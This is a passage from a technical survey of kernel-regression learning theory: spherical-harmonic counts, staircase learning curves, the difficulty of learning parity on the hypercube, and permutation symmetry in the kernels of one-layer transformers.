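where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In 100 dimensions, for instance, there are 5,050 products of two coordinates, counting squares. The sum of all the squares is constant on the sphere, which leaves 5,049 harmonics of degree two. The table applies the bound DL ≤ n, which holds for any ridge, to d = 100.

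| Degree k | Example | Independent functions N(k, 100) | 100ᵏ/k! | Minimum samples for learnability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 5,049 | 5,000 | 2,525 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 171,600 | 166,667 | 85,800 |
| 4 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4,416,225 | 4,166,667 | 2,208,113 |

For a fixed degree k and a large dimension d, N(k, d) is close to dᵏ/k!. The number of samples needed to learn a polynomial of degree k therefore grows as dᵏ, so doubling the dimension multiplies the number needed for a cubic by about eight. But dᵏ overestimates N(k, d) by a factor of roughly k!. For a cubic in 100 dimensions, it gives a million instead of 171,600.

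A function can depend on a single coordinate and still have a high degree. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x₁³ − 3x₁ on a sphere of radius √d. Any rotationally symmetric kernel needs roughly d³ samples to beat a constant prediction on this function. The kernel treats all directions alike, so a cubic along one direction is as hard to learn as a cubic with thousands of terms. Networks that learn features can find the relevant direction and then need far fewer samples.

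### How activation and depth divide the trace

The number of functions puts an upper bound on λₖ, but the value of λₖ depends on the kernel. Ghorbani and colleagues show that for smooth kernels in high dimension, λₖ is close to h⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/dᵏ, where h⁽ᵏ⁾(0) is the k-th derivative of h at zero. Multiplying by the number of functions, dᵏ/k!, gives h⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/k!, the coefficient of tᵏ in the power series of h. If the trace is 1, this coefficient is approximately degree k's share of the trace.

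Take an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. Its NNGP kernel is

h(t) = (√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t))/π = 1/π + t/2 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(24π) + …

A second hidden layer applies the same function again, which gives h(h(t)).

| Degree | Share of trace, one hidden layer | Share of trace, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.32 | 0.49 |
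| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 and above | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With one hidden layer, the harmonics of degree 3 and every higher odd degree have eigenvalue zero. The ReLU of u equals u/2 + |u|/2, a linear function plus an even one, so a sum of such units cannot produce an odd function unless it is linear. No number of samples is therefore enough to learn the cubic harmonic x₁x₂x₃. The network's tangent kernel has the same zero eigenvalues. Basri and colleagues showed in 2019 that shallow networks without bias cannot learn these functions, and derived the eigenvalues for networks with bias, which are not zero at these degrees. Shifting the activation, for instance to max(u − 0.5, 0), also removes the zeros, and Ghorbani and colleagues use this version in their experiments.

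The second hidden layer removes the gap too, because squares and products of the terms in h(t) include odd powers. Depth has less effect on the eigenvalues at very high degrees. Bietti and Bach proved that, in a fixed dimension, the eigenvalues of deep ReLU kernels decay at the same rate as those of shallow ones.

The shares also determine how close the bound is to the truth. When a family reaches learnability 1/2, the regression has usually learned the lower degrees almost completely and the higher degrees hardly at all. Solving the effective-ridge equation under this assumption gives

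n ≈ N(k, d) · (1/2 + (ridge + share of higher degrees)/(share of degree k)).

The bound is nearly exact if the ridge is small and little of the trace lies above degree k. For the kernel with two hidden layers, in 100 dimensions with zero ridge, the full equation gives about 120 samples for a linear function, 5,100 for a quadratic and 310,000 for a cubic. These are two to four times the minimum.

### The staircase

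Suppose a target has 50% of its mean square in linear functions, 30% in quadratic ones and 20% in cubic ones. For the same two-layer kernel, with zero ridge and noiseless labels, the effective ridge predicts the following learning curve in 100 dimensions.

| Samples | Learnability, linear | Learnability, quadratic | Learnability, cubic | Squared error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
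| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The regression learns the target's components in order of degree. In very high dimension, the error would stay at 0.5 until n reached the order of d²/2, then drop to 0.2 and stay there until n reached the order of d³/6. The error plotted against log n/log d is a staircase with drops near 1, 2 and 3.

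In 100 dimensions the steps are still sloped. Raising learnability from 0.09 to 0.91 takes about 100 times as many samples, but there are only 50 times as many quadratic functions as linear ones, and 34 times as many cubic as quadratic. The regression therefore starts learning each degree before it has finished learning the previous one. Degree k + 1 has about d/(k + 1) times as many functions as degree k, so the steps become flatter as the dimension d grows. With only one hidden layer, the error on this target would never fall below 0.2, because the cubic part would have eigenvalue zero.

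### Theorems for the flat steps

Counting dimensions gives a lower bound on the error of any method that fits the data with a fixed kernel. Every predictor of the form α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ) lies in a space of at most n dimensions. If we project the D orthonormal harmonics of one degree onto this space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most n. By symmetry, these squared lengths have the same average over training sets, so each average is at most n/D. The expected squared error for a harmonic target is therefore at least 1 − n/D, even if we choose the weights α with full knowledge of the target. For a cubic harmonic in 100 dimensions, 10,000 samples leave an expected squared error of at least 0.94.

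Ghorbani and colleagues prove a stronger result of this kind for inputs uniform on the sphere. Suppose n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ), for an integer ℓ and some fixed δ > 0. Then, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, the error of any kernel method is at least the mean square of the part of the target above degree ℓ, up to a vanishing correction. The result covers every loss function with the usual kernel penalty, and it holds for a given target, not just the worst one.

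They also prove that kernel regression reaches this limit if n is much larger than d^ℓ log d and still below d^(ℓ+1−δ). This second result needs two further conditions:

- The eigenvalues of all degrees up to ℓ must be at least of order d^(−ℓ) times the trace that lies in higher degrees. A kernel with a gap at one of these degrees fails this condition.
- The ridge must be positive but no larger than d^ℓ times the smallest of those eigenvalues. It can be so small that the predictor almost exactly fits noisy labels, because the unlearned higher degrees already act as a ridge.

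Under these conditions, the regression finds only the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Both theorems hold in the limit of growing dimension, so they do not by themselves guarantee flat steps at d = 100.

The behaviour does not depend on the exact geometry of the sphere. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, extend it to a general class of kernels and data, including inputs uniform on the corners of a hypercube, and allow the ridge to be exactly zero. If we number the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, the regression learns the first m eigenfunctions and none of the others when

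(1/λₘ) Σ λⱼ ≪ n ≪ (1/λₘ₊₁) Σ λⱼ, with both sums over j > m.

This is the rule n = R/λ, where the effective ridge R is the sum of the eigenvalues of all eigenfunctions not yet learned. On the sphere, the condition holds between the steps because the eigenvalues drop by a factor of order d from one degree to the next.

Mei and colleagues also assume that the leading eigenfunctions are not concentrated on a few inputs, which rules out the process with uncorrelated outputs that Sollich and Halees used as a counterexample. They further assume that the part of k(x, x) from the unlearned eigenfunctions is nearly the same for almost all inputs. They describe this as a symmetry condition, since it makes most inputs roughly equivalent.

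*A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024) narrows the gap between the steps by obtaining the same error for any n much larger than d^ℓ and much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), without the extra factors of log d and d^(−δ). However, its correction term is proportional to the noise plus the target's kernel norm (the square root of the penalty Σ cₘ²/λₘ). This norm is large for high-degree targets, so the result is less precise for them.

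### What happens at the edge of a step

These theorems leave out sample sizes comparable to N(ℓ, d), where the regression is in the middle of learning degree ℓ. Two papers calculate the error there: Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, and Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*. Let F be the mean square of the target's degree-ℓ part, H that of its higher-degree part, and s² the variance of the label noise. The squared error is then

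B·F + H + V·(H + s²).

B falls from 1 to 0 as n passes through the step. V is close to zero well before and well after the step, and peaks when n equals the number of harmonics. The higher-degree part of the target appears next to s² because it has the same effect on the regression as random noise.

The values of N harmonics at n training points form an n × N matrix. The error peaks at n = N because the matrix is then square and has some singular values close to zero, so fitting noise along the corresponding directions requires very large coefficients. The trace in higher degrees reduces this effect by acting as a ridge. If this higher-degree trace is a hundredth of the trace in degree ℓ and the explicit ridge is zero, V reaches about 4.5, and the error can rise sharply before it falls. For cubic functions and the ReLU kernel with two hidden layers, V is about 0.13 at n = N. A staircase can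 therefore have a peak at every step or none at all, depending on the kernel, the noise and the target.

Both papers prove that, as d grows, the spectrum of this matrix approaches the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which is the spectrum for a matrix of independent random entries. The resulting error formulas agree with those from the effective ridge, so on the sphere, assuming that eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables gives a provably correct answer.

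The proofs require the part of the target at degree ℓ and above to be random, with no preferred direction within a degree. Misiakiewicz shows that the formula would also hold for a fixed target if the matrix had a further regularity property, but proving that property for degrees of two or more remains a challenge. Xiao and colleagues also leave the question of fixed targets open, but report experiments in which the formula still works.

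### Tests at finite width

The number of parameters also limits what a finite network in the kernel regime can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues consider unlimited data and N hidden units with random, fixed input weights. If only the output weights are trainable and N lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the network can fit polynomials up to degree ℓ. If the network is instead linearized in its input weights, it has Nd trainable parameters and can fit polynomials one degree higher. In 100 dimensions, there are 5,049 independent quadratic functions. The first model needs thousands of hidden units to fit them, while the second has that many parameters with about 50 hidden units.

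Their simulations follow this pattern at moderate dimensions. When only the output weights were trained, the model did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic target in 20, 30, 50 or 100 dimensions. The version linearized in the input weights learned the quadratic in 30 and 50 dimensions, and its error appeared to fall towards zero with more samples.

Mei and colleagues varied the number of hidden units and the number of samples in 50 dimensions, training only the output weights. Their target was a polynomial of degree four. Degrees one and two each contributed 40% of its mean square, and degrees three and four each contributed 10%. With about 125,000 (50³) samples and as many units, the error was still clearly above zero. The number of harmonics suggests the same result, since there are 291,550 of degree four in 50 dimensions, more than the number of samples or units. The smaller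 of the sample and unit counts limited performance, and the error had a large peak where the two were equal.

The hidden weights in these simulations are fixed, so the models stay in the kernel regime. But Simon and colleagues trained all the layers of their networks, which had four hidden ReLU layers of width 500. Their targets included spherical harmonics on a sphere in eight dimensions. They measured learnabilities for degrees 0 to 7 at 8 and 64 samples, averaged them over 30 random datasets and initializations, and compared them with the predictions. The measured values were close to the predicted curve, both for the trained networks and for exact regression with the tangent kernel.

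Simon and colleagues kept these networks close to the kernel regime by scaling the weights as the tangent-kernel theory requires, subtracting the untrained network's output, and using learning rates of 0.5 or 0.1. Higher rates made training faster, but the results tended to match the theory less well.

The experiment tests whether the eigenvalues predict what a trained network learns. Eight dimensions are too few to test for growth as dᵏ, because the first three degrees contain only 8, 35 and 112 functions. A further experiment used the corners of an eight-dimensional hypercube and networks with widths from 20 to infinity. The networks learned the lower-degree functions better at every width.

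## Parity, a one-dimensional symmetry class that is hard to learn

Parity is hard to learn even though it belongs to a small family, whereas on the sphere the polynomials that need more samples belong to larger families. Its inputs are the 2ᵈ corners of a hypercube, where each of the d coordinates is +1 or −1. Parity is the product of these coordinates, so it equals +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Changing any single coordinate therefore flips its sign.

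### The symmetries of the cube

Suppose the data are uniform over the corners of the cube. All corners are the same distance from the origin, so the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on x·y. Flipping the signs of the same coordinates in both inputs, or permuting the coordinates of both in the same way, doesn't change x·y. These transformations also map the cube to itself, so they are symmetries of both the kernel and the data distribution.

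For a set S of coordinates, let χ_S be the product of the coordinates in S, with χ_S = 1 if S is empty. These 2ᵈ products form an orthogonal basis for the functions on the cube. Flipping coordinate i multiplies χ_S by −1 if i is in S and does nothing otherwise. No two products change sign under exactly the same flips, so each product is an eigenfunction. Permuting the coordinates maps the products of k coordinates to one another, so these products span an irrep of dimension C(d, k) and share an eigenvalue λₖ. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) shows by direct calculation that the eigenvalue is shared.

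In ten dimensions, the sizes of these families for k = 0 to 10 are 1, 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1. The constant function is the only member of the k = 0 family, and parity is the only member of the k = 10 family. Since D = 1 for parity, the bound λ ≤ trace/D only limits its eigenvalue to at most the whole trace, and DL ≤ n gives no constraint once there is at least one sample.

Other bounds based on counting functions have the same gap. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, shows that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)C(d, k) samples to guarantee an expected squared error of ε on every product of k coordinates. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 183,000 samples for k = 10, but 20 for k = 19 and one for k = 20. By the same argument, a guarantee covering all 2ᵈ products requires at least (1 − ε)2ᵈ samples, but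 we can't tell from this bound which products are hard.

Symmetry under flips and permutations is not enough to prove that parity is hard, because some network kernels with this symmetry learn it easily. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) study a network with one hidden layer whose input weights are random +1s and −1s. In one of their results, only the output weights are trained, so the kernel is fixed. Each hidden unit's output depends only on how many coordinates of x agree with its weights, and so does parity, up to a sign set by the weights. For a ReLU clipped at 5, with a suitable bias, their calculation implies that parity has an eigenvalue of order 1/d, while the trace is at most 25. The network learns parity perfectly from a number of samples polynomial in d. They also prove that noisy gradient descent fails if the initial weights are Gaussian.

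### Why Gaussian weights put parity last

For a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, Yang and Salman write the kernel as a power series in t = x·y/d and show that none of its coefficients is negative. They use this to prove that

λ₀ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₄ ≥ … and λ₁ ≥ λ₃ ≥ λ₅ ≥ …

Parity therefore has the smallest eigenvalue among the products whose degree is even, if d is even, or odd, if d is odd.

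A counting argument explains the ordering. For the kernel tʳ, the eigenvalue λₖ is the average of

z₁z₂…zₖ · ((z₁ + … + z_d)/d)ʳ

over all corners z. Expanding the power gives one term for each word of length r written with the letters 1 to d. A term averages to zero unless each of the letters 1 to k occurs an odd number of times in the word and every other letter occurs an even number of times. So λₖ is the fraction of words with this pattern.

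We can turn any word with the pattern for k into one with the pattern for k − 2. At the first place where letter k − 1 or letter k occurs, we replace it with the other of the two, so both letters now occur an even number of times. Different words stay different, so at least as many words have the pattern for k − 2 as for k, and λₖ₋₂ ≥ λₖ. The network's kernel is a sum of powers with nonnegative weights, so its eigenvalues have the same ordering.

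Parity requires every letter to occur an odd number of times, which is impossible in a word with fewer than d letters, so its eigenvalue comes entirely from the powers tᵈ and above. At r = d, only d! of the dᵈ words qualify, one for each ordering of the alphabet. In ten dimensions, the fraction is 0.00036.

Parity can have a very small eigenvalue, as it does for the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − y|²/(2d)). This kernel has trace 1, and on the cube it is proportional to the kernel of a network with one hidden layer and an exponential activation. In ten dimensions, Yang and Salman's formula gives an eigenvalue of 0.39 for the constant function and 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for parity, although each function spans a one-dimensional irrep. With a ridge of 1, the constant function reaches learnability 1/2 after about three samples, while parity needs about 27 billion.

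Removing the ridge does not solve the problem. If we train without it on every corner of the ten-dimensional cube except one, regression with this Gaussian kernel predicts −395 times the correct value at the missing corner. Regression with this kernel favours functions that have similar values at nearby corners, but all ten neighbours of the missing corner have the opposite label.

### From the ordering to a number of samples

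Simon and colleagues combine the ordering with the conservation law, which says that the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to at most n. Take d odd. There are 2ᵈ⁻¹ products of odd degree, and parity has the smallest eigenvalue among them. By the formula λ/(λ + R/n), it also has the smallest learnability, which can be at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹. The expected squared error is at least (1 − L)², so an error of ε requires

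n ≥ 2ᵈ⁻¹(1 − √ε).

For even d, the same argument applies to the products of even degree. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes at least 461 samples in ten dimensions and about 472,000 in twenty. Both are 45% of the number of corners, so each further coordinate doubles the bound. This result extends a 2006 proof by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux that parity is exponentially hard for Gaussian kernels. The extension is slightly less certain than DL ≤ n because it relies on the approximate effective-ridge formula.

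The ordering allows eigenvalues to be equal, and Yang and Salman found an example. They computed the kernel of a 32-layer network on the seven-dimensional cube, with large weights, no biases and the S-shaped activation erf. The even-degree eigenvalues were all zero and the odd-degree ones were all equal, so parity had as large an eigenvalue as a single coordinate.

This is the best case the ordering allows, but parity still gets only 1/64 of the trace. The kernel gives two identical inputs a similarity of 1, two opposite inputs −1, and any other pair 0. Regression with no ridge therefore predicts the correct label at each training corner and its opposite, and zero elsewhere. With training corners from n different opposite pairs, the learnability of parity is exactly n/64, the most the bound allows.

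The difficulty of learning parity depends on the method. Lavie and Ringel note that, without label noise, Gaussian elimination can learn a parity function from a number of samples proportional to d. It treats each labeled sample as a linear equation modulo 2 and solves for the set of coordinates in the product.

### Extending the cube to a sphere

Symmetry can still show that parity is hard to learn if we use a larger group. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) describes a general strategy for proving that a single fixed target h is hard. A learning algorithm with a symmetry group does equally well on every transformed target h(gx), so h is hard if the class of these targets is too large to learn. Sign flips and permutations turn parity only into itself or its negative. But a kernel that depends only on x·y is also symmetric under every rotation, so its class includes all rotated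 copies of parity.

Most rotations move the corners off the cube, so Lavie and Ringel extend the functions to the sphere of radius √d that passes through all the corners. On the sphere, x₁x₂…x_d is a harmonic of degree d, because no coordinate occurs twice and its second derivatives along the axes are therefore all zero. Rotations mix it with functions that are zero at every corner of the cube. For example, turning the first two axes by 45 degrees replaces x₁x₂ with (x₁² − x₂²)/2. Parity now belongs to a family of 68,068 functions in ten dimensions and about 51 billion in twenty.

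Lavie and Ringel train on corners but measure how much of parity the regression recovers over the whole sphere. They average the product of parity and the prediction over the sphere, then divide by the mean square of parity there. If N is the number of harmonics of degree d and m is that mean square, recovering a fraction L requires

n ≥ σ²L · mN/trace.

The factor m appears because the corners are unusually informative about parity. The square of parity is 1 at every corner, but its average over the sphere is 0.0027 in ten dimensions. For a kernel with trace 1 and a ridge of 1, recovering 90% of parity takes at least 165 samples in ten dimensions and about 189,000 in twenty. For large d, the bound grows in proportion to (4e/3^1.5)ᵈ/√d, or about 2.09ᵈ/√d.

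Since 2.09 is greater than 2, the bound eventually exceeds the number of corners, at around 70 dimensions for this ridge and trace. This is possible because n counts repeated samples and the ridge is fixed. If the training set contains every corner exactly once, regression recovers a fraction 2ᵈλ/(2ᵈλ + σ²) of parity on the cube, where λ is its eigenvalue there. For the Gaussian kernel in ten dimensions with a ridge of 1, that fraction is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Repeated samples gradually reduce the ridge's effect. The bound also applies to learning parity on the whole sphere, which is more demanding than getting the corners right, because a function can match parity at every corner and differ from it elsewhere.

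When the ridge is zero, the sphere bound vanishes and only the bound from the ordering of the eigenvalues is useful. However, the sphere bound holds for any training set made of corners, while the ordering bound needs uniform data.

### Data on which parity looks constant

Lavie and Ringel use a deliberately extreme dataset to explain what it means to recover parity over the sphere. Let d be even, and suppose that 99% of the inputs are all +1s or all −1s, and the other 1% are uniform over the cube. Parity is +1 on both common inputs, so a predictor that always outputs 1 is correct 99.5% of the time. Kernel regression can learn this constant from a few samples.

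The regression seems to have learned parity when tested on new data from the same source. But the constant is right only half the time on uniformly drawn corners, and it recovers none of parity over the sphere, where parity averages to zero. Lavie and Ringel's bound limits how well the regression can reproduce parity on inputs that the training data rarely or never include. They warn against reading it as a prediction of poor performance on the training distribution, where a simple function may match a hard one. For more complicated domains, they leave open which distribution to use to test whether a model has truly learned a function.

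### Choosing the symmetry group

The same function can belong to families of very different sizes, depending on which symmetries we use. In ten dimensions:

| Symmetries used | Functions in the family of x₁x₂ | Functions in the family of parity |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips | 1 | 1 |
| Sign flips and permutations | 45 | 1 |
| All rotations and reflections | 54 | 68,068 |

Adding transformations to a group can merge families but never split them, because if the larger group maps a space to itself, so does the smaller group. The largest available group therefore gives the most informative bound on an eigenvalue, so Lavie and Ringel recommend evaluating the regression on a distribution that has all the symmetries of the kernel, even if the training data do not.

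The available symmetry group depends on the kernel. The network with random +1 and −1 input weights is symmetric under sign flips and permutations but not under all rotations, so the last row of the table does not apply to it, and it can learn parity easily.

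## Transformers and the order of tokens

For a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the relevant symmetry concerns the order of the input. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines information from different positions using an operation called attention. Lavie and colleagues analyse a transformer with one attention layer that takes L context tokens followed by one final token and predicts the next token.

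### Why permuting the context does not change the kernel

The network first turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's position. An attention head then computes a score between the final token and every token in the sequence, converts the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted sum of other vectors computed from the tokens. The usual conversion is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights add to 1. A small fully connected network turns the head's output into a prediction.

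All of these steps use the same weight matrices at every position, so the positional encodings are the only parameters specific to a position. If the network learns its encodings, initialization draws them independently from the same distribution for all context positions. Swapping tokens 3 and 7 in both inputs gives the same outputs as leaving the tokens in place and swapping the encodings of positions 3 and 7. Because both encodings come from the same distribution, this swap does not change an average over random networks. The kernel therefore satisfies k(gX, gY) = k(X, Y) for every permutation g of the context tokens. These permutations leave the final token in place because the network makes its prediction there.

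A trained network usually lacks this symmetry because training gives different positions different encodings. The argument requires the symmetry only at initialization and also applies to the tangent kernel.

The kernel has the symmetry but is not invariant. Permuting the tokens of only one input changes which tokens in the two inputs share a position, and the kernel depends on this through the positional encodings. Without those encodings, the output of this one-layer network would depend only on the final token and on how often each word occurs in the context. The kernel would then be invariant, so regression could not learn anything about word order.

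The argument does not apply to some transformers. If the positional encodings are a fixed function of position, exchanging two of them gives a different network. In deeper language models, each token usually attends only to earlier tokens, which also makes the positions unequal.

The kernel description requires many attention heads. Hron and colleagues proved in 2020 that the output of a random attention layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of heads grows. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) shows that with a fixed number of heads and the standard scaling, the output does not become Gaussian however wide the layer is. The attention scores stay random at infinite width, and the output is Gaussian only given their values. Practical models have between 1 and 128 heads per layer, according to Sakai and colleagues. With few heads, the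 permutation symmetry survives, but the average prediction is no longer exactly kernel regression.

In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) calculate that their model would need more than 10²⁴ hidden units to behave like its kernel on MNIST. This result has little bearing here because attention in their model runs across the training examples, not across the tokens of one input.

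### Families of functions of L tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, coded as +1 and −1, and all orderings of a context are equally likely. Any function of the context is then a sum of products in which each token xₐ appears at most once. Lavie and colleagues prove that the irreps in this space of functions correspond to the partitions (L − k, k), the ways of splitting L into two parts with k no larger than L − k.

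A short count gives their dimensions. There are C(L, k) products of k different tokens, and for k up to L/2 the space they span contains one copy of each irrep from 0 to k. The products of k − 1 tokens contain one copy of each irrep from 0 to k − 1. The difference is the dimension of irrep k:

D = C(L, k) − C(L, k − 1).

For a fixed k and a long context, this is close to Lᵏ/k!, so the minimum number of samples grows as Lᵏ. The table gives the values for L = 100, with the minimum calculated from the condition that D times the learnability is at most n.

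| k | A function in the irrep | Dimension | Copies of the irrep | Minimum samples for learnability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of +1 tokens | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| 2 | (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) | 4,850 | 97 | 2,425 |
| 3 | (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄)(x₅ − x₆) | 156,750 | 95 | 78,375 |

Functions with k = 0 form the trivial irrep and ignore word order. The k = 1 irrep, called the standard irrep, contains comparisons between positions, such as whether +1 occurs at position 1 rather than position 2. The example for k = 2 combines two comparisons. It is zero unless tokens 1 and 2 differ and tokens 3 and 4 differ, and its sign shows whether the two pairs differ in the same direction.

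Ordinary targets usually mix irreps. If the 100 tokens are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the token at position 7 has 99% of its mean square in the standard irrep and 1% in the trivial one. Lavie and Ringel note that copying heads, which repeat an earlier token, split into the same two irreps. The product x₇x₈, which indicates whether tokens 7 and 8 match, has 98% of its mean square in the irrep with k = 2. Learning to read one position therefore takes on the order of L samples, and learning to compare two positions takes on the order of L².

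The trivial irrep occurs 101 times because the number of +1 tokens can take 101 values, so the functions of that number form a space of dimension 101. This space contains both the majority vote and parity. A fully symmetric function such as parity can still have a small eigenvalue, although Lavie and colleagues summarize their result as a bias of transformers towards more symmetric functions.

### The sign irrep

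The permutation group has a second one-dimensional irrep, the sign irrep. It consists of functions that change sign whenever two tokens are swapped. If two positions hold the same word, swapping them leaves the context unchanged, so the function must be zero on that context. If the vocabulary has fewer words than the context has positions, some word always repeats, so the function is zero everywhere. For example, with a two-word vocabulary, the sign irrep does not occur for contexts of three or more tokens.

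It does occur when the vocabulary has at least L words. An example is the function that equals +1 if sorting the context alphabetically takes an even number of swaps, −1 if it takes an odd number, and 0 if any word repeats.

Lavie and colleagues conjecture that the eigenvalue of the sign irrep is exponentially small in L for every NNGP and tangent kernel. They base this on the irrep's complexity. If the inputs are L real numbers, a nonzero polynomial that changes sign under every swap must have the product of all the differences xₐ − x_b as a factor, so its degree is at least L(L − 1)/2. This minimum is 45 for ten inputs and 4,950 for a hundred. The sign irrep has dimension one, so, as with parity, its dimension cannot be used to prove the conjecture.

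In some cases, a larger symmetry group lets us prove a lower bound on the number of samples. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) points out that most architectures used in practice, including transformers, have a tangent kernel at initialization that stays the same if we relabel the vocabulary in both inputs. Suppose the tokens are independent and all V words are equally likely. Relabelling then mixes the functions in the sign irrep, which form two families of dimensions C(V − 1, L) and C(V − 1, L − 1). For contexts of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 20 words, both dimensions are 92,378, so reaching learnability 1/2 on the alphabetical-order function takes at least 46,189 samples. If the vocabulary has exactly L words, there is only one sign function and this bound disappears.

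### A target in the trivial irrep that needs L samples

Lavie and colleagues solve one example almost completely. The data come from hidden Markov models, in which the probability of each token depends on an unobserved state. These models have two states, which strictly alternate, and a vocabulary of two tokens. The first token has probability p in one state and q in the other. Each sequence has its own p and q, drawn at random from fixed ranges, and the two states are equally likely to come first. The task is to give the probability of the next token.

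If L is even, the next token has the same hidden state as the even-numbered positions, so the frequency of the first word at those positions is a natural estimate of the probability that it comes next. Reordering the tokens within the even positions or within the odd positions does not change the probability of the sequence, but exchanging an odd token with an even one can. The data are therefore symmetric only under permutations that keep the even and odd positions separate, and this smaller permutation group determines the irreps.

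To get explicit eigenvalues, they replace the softmax with linear attention, which uses the scores themselves, divided by L + 1, as weights. They also remove the nonlinearity from the fully connected part. The kernel is then

k(X, Y) = (x_last · y_last)/(8(L + 1)²) · Σ (xₐ · y_b + δₐ_b)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions a and b. The product xₐ · y_b is 1 if token a of X is the same word as token b of Y, and 0 otherwise. The term δₐ_b is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, and comes from the positional encodings. The square appears because each token affects the output twice, once through its score and once through the vector that the score multiplies.

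For long contexts, this kernel can represent only linear functions of the context tokens, with separate coefficients for each value of the final token. There are 2L + 2 independent functions of this kind, or 202 for L = 100. They form six copies of the trivial irrep and four copies of a standard irrep of dimension L/2 − 1. We only have to diagonalize two 3 × 3 matrices, one for each value of the final token, instead of a 202 × 202 matrix.

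| Functions | Number | Growth of the eigenvalue with L |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and overall word frequency | 4 | Constant |
| Difference between odd and even positions | 2 | 1/L |
| All other linear functions | 2L − 4 | 1/L² |

The target lies in the trivial irrep of the smaller group, yet the network needs about L samples to learn it. The network has to give the even positions more weight than the odd ones, which requires the functions in the second row. These functions have small eigenvalues because only the L pairs of positions with a = b in the kernel formula can distinguish odd positions from even ones, while all of the roughly L² pairs contribute to the overall word frequency.

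A longer context can therefore increase the error when data are scarce. For a fixed number of samples, the predicted error is lowest at a context length proportional to that number.

Lavie and colleagues compared these predictions with exact Gaussian-process regression. In training, p lay between 0.40 and 0.43 and q between 0.50 and 0.53, while in testing both ranged from 0 to 1. The predicted errors were close to the exact ones on both distributions. Putting a nonlinearity back into the fully connected part barely changed the number of samples the regression needed to learn each component.

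### What softmax changes

With softmax attention, the eigenvalues could no longer be solved for analytically, so they were measured numerically at several context lengths. As the context length L grew, the eigenvalues in the trivial irrep stayed constant, and those in the standard irrep fell as 1/L, the slowest decline that its dimension allows. The number of samples needed to learn the target should therefore not grow with context length.

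This scaling is less certain at much greater lengths. The standard irrep's share of the trace measures how strongly a random network's output depends on which positions hold which words. If a head spreads its weight evenly, each token contributes about 1/L to the output. The squares of these L contributions sum to about 1/L, and dividing that share among roughly L functions gives eigenvalues of order 1/L², as in linear attention. Eigenvalues of order 1/L require heads that put a fixed fraction of their weight on a few tokens, even in a long context.

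For a single layer with Gaussian inputs, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that the output and gradients of softmax attention approach those of a normalized linear version as the prompt gets longer. Linear attention consistently performed better in the paper's experiments, by a margin that shrank with prompt length. But which performs better depends on the task. In single-location regression, where one token in the sequence determines the label, *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention can reach a lower error than linear attention. Linear attention is at a further disadvantage when sequences vary in length.

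Softmax does not make every symmetric target easy either. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, consider softmax attention on L tokens, each a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. Their target is proportional to

Σ x₁ᵃx₂ᵇx₃ᵇ, summed over all positions a and b,

where xᵢᵃ is coordinate i of token a. Permuting the tokens does not change this sum, so the target lies in the trivial irrep. Even so, they estimate that the network's fixed kernel needs on the order of Ld³ samples. The factor d³ reflects another symmetry, since rotating all the token vectors together mixes the target with a family of about d³ similar functions. The factor L does not come from the dimension of any irrep.

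If the heads can adapt to the target, the estimate drops to √(HLd³), where H is the number of heads. For H = 2, d = 8 and L = 720, this is about 860 samples, compared with about 370,000 for the fixed kernel, leaving out constant factors. The derivation is heuristic, but Rubin and colleagues tested it on trained two-head networks with d = 8 and 16, contexts of up to 720 tokens, and between 350 and 1,000 samples. They plotted how much of the target the networks had learned against the number of samples divided by √(Ld³), and the results fell on a single curve. These networks therefore learned from far fewer samples than the fixed kernel would need.

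### Comparison with fully connected networks

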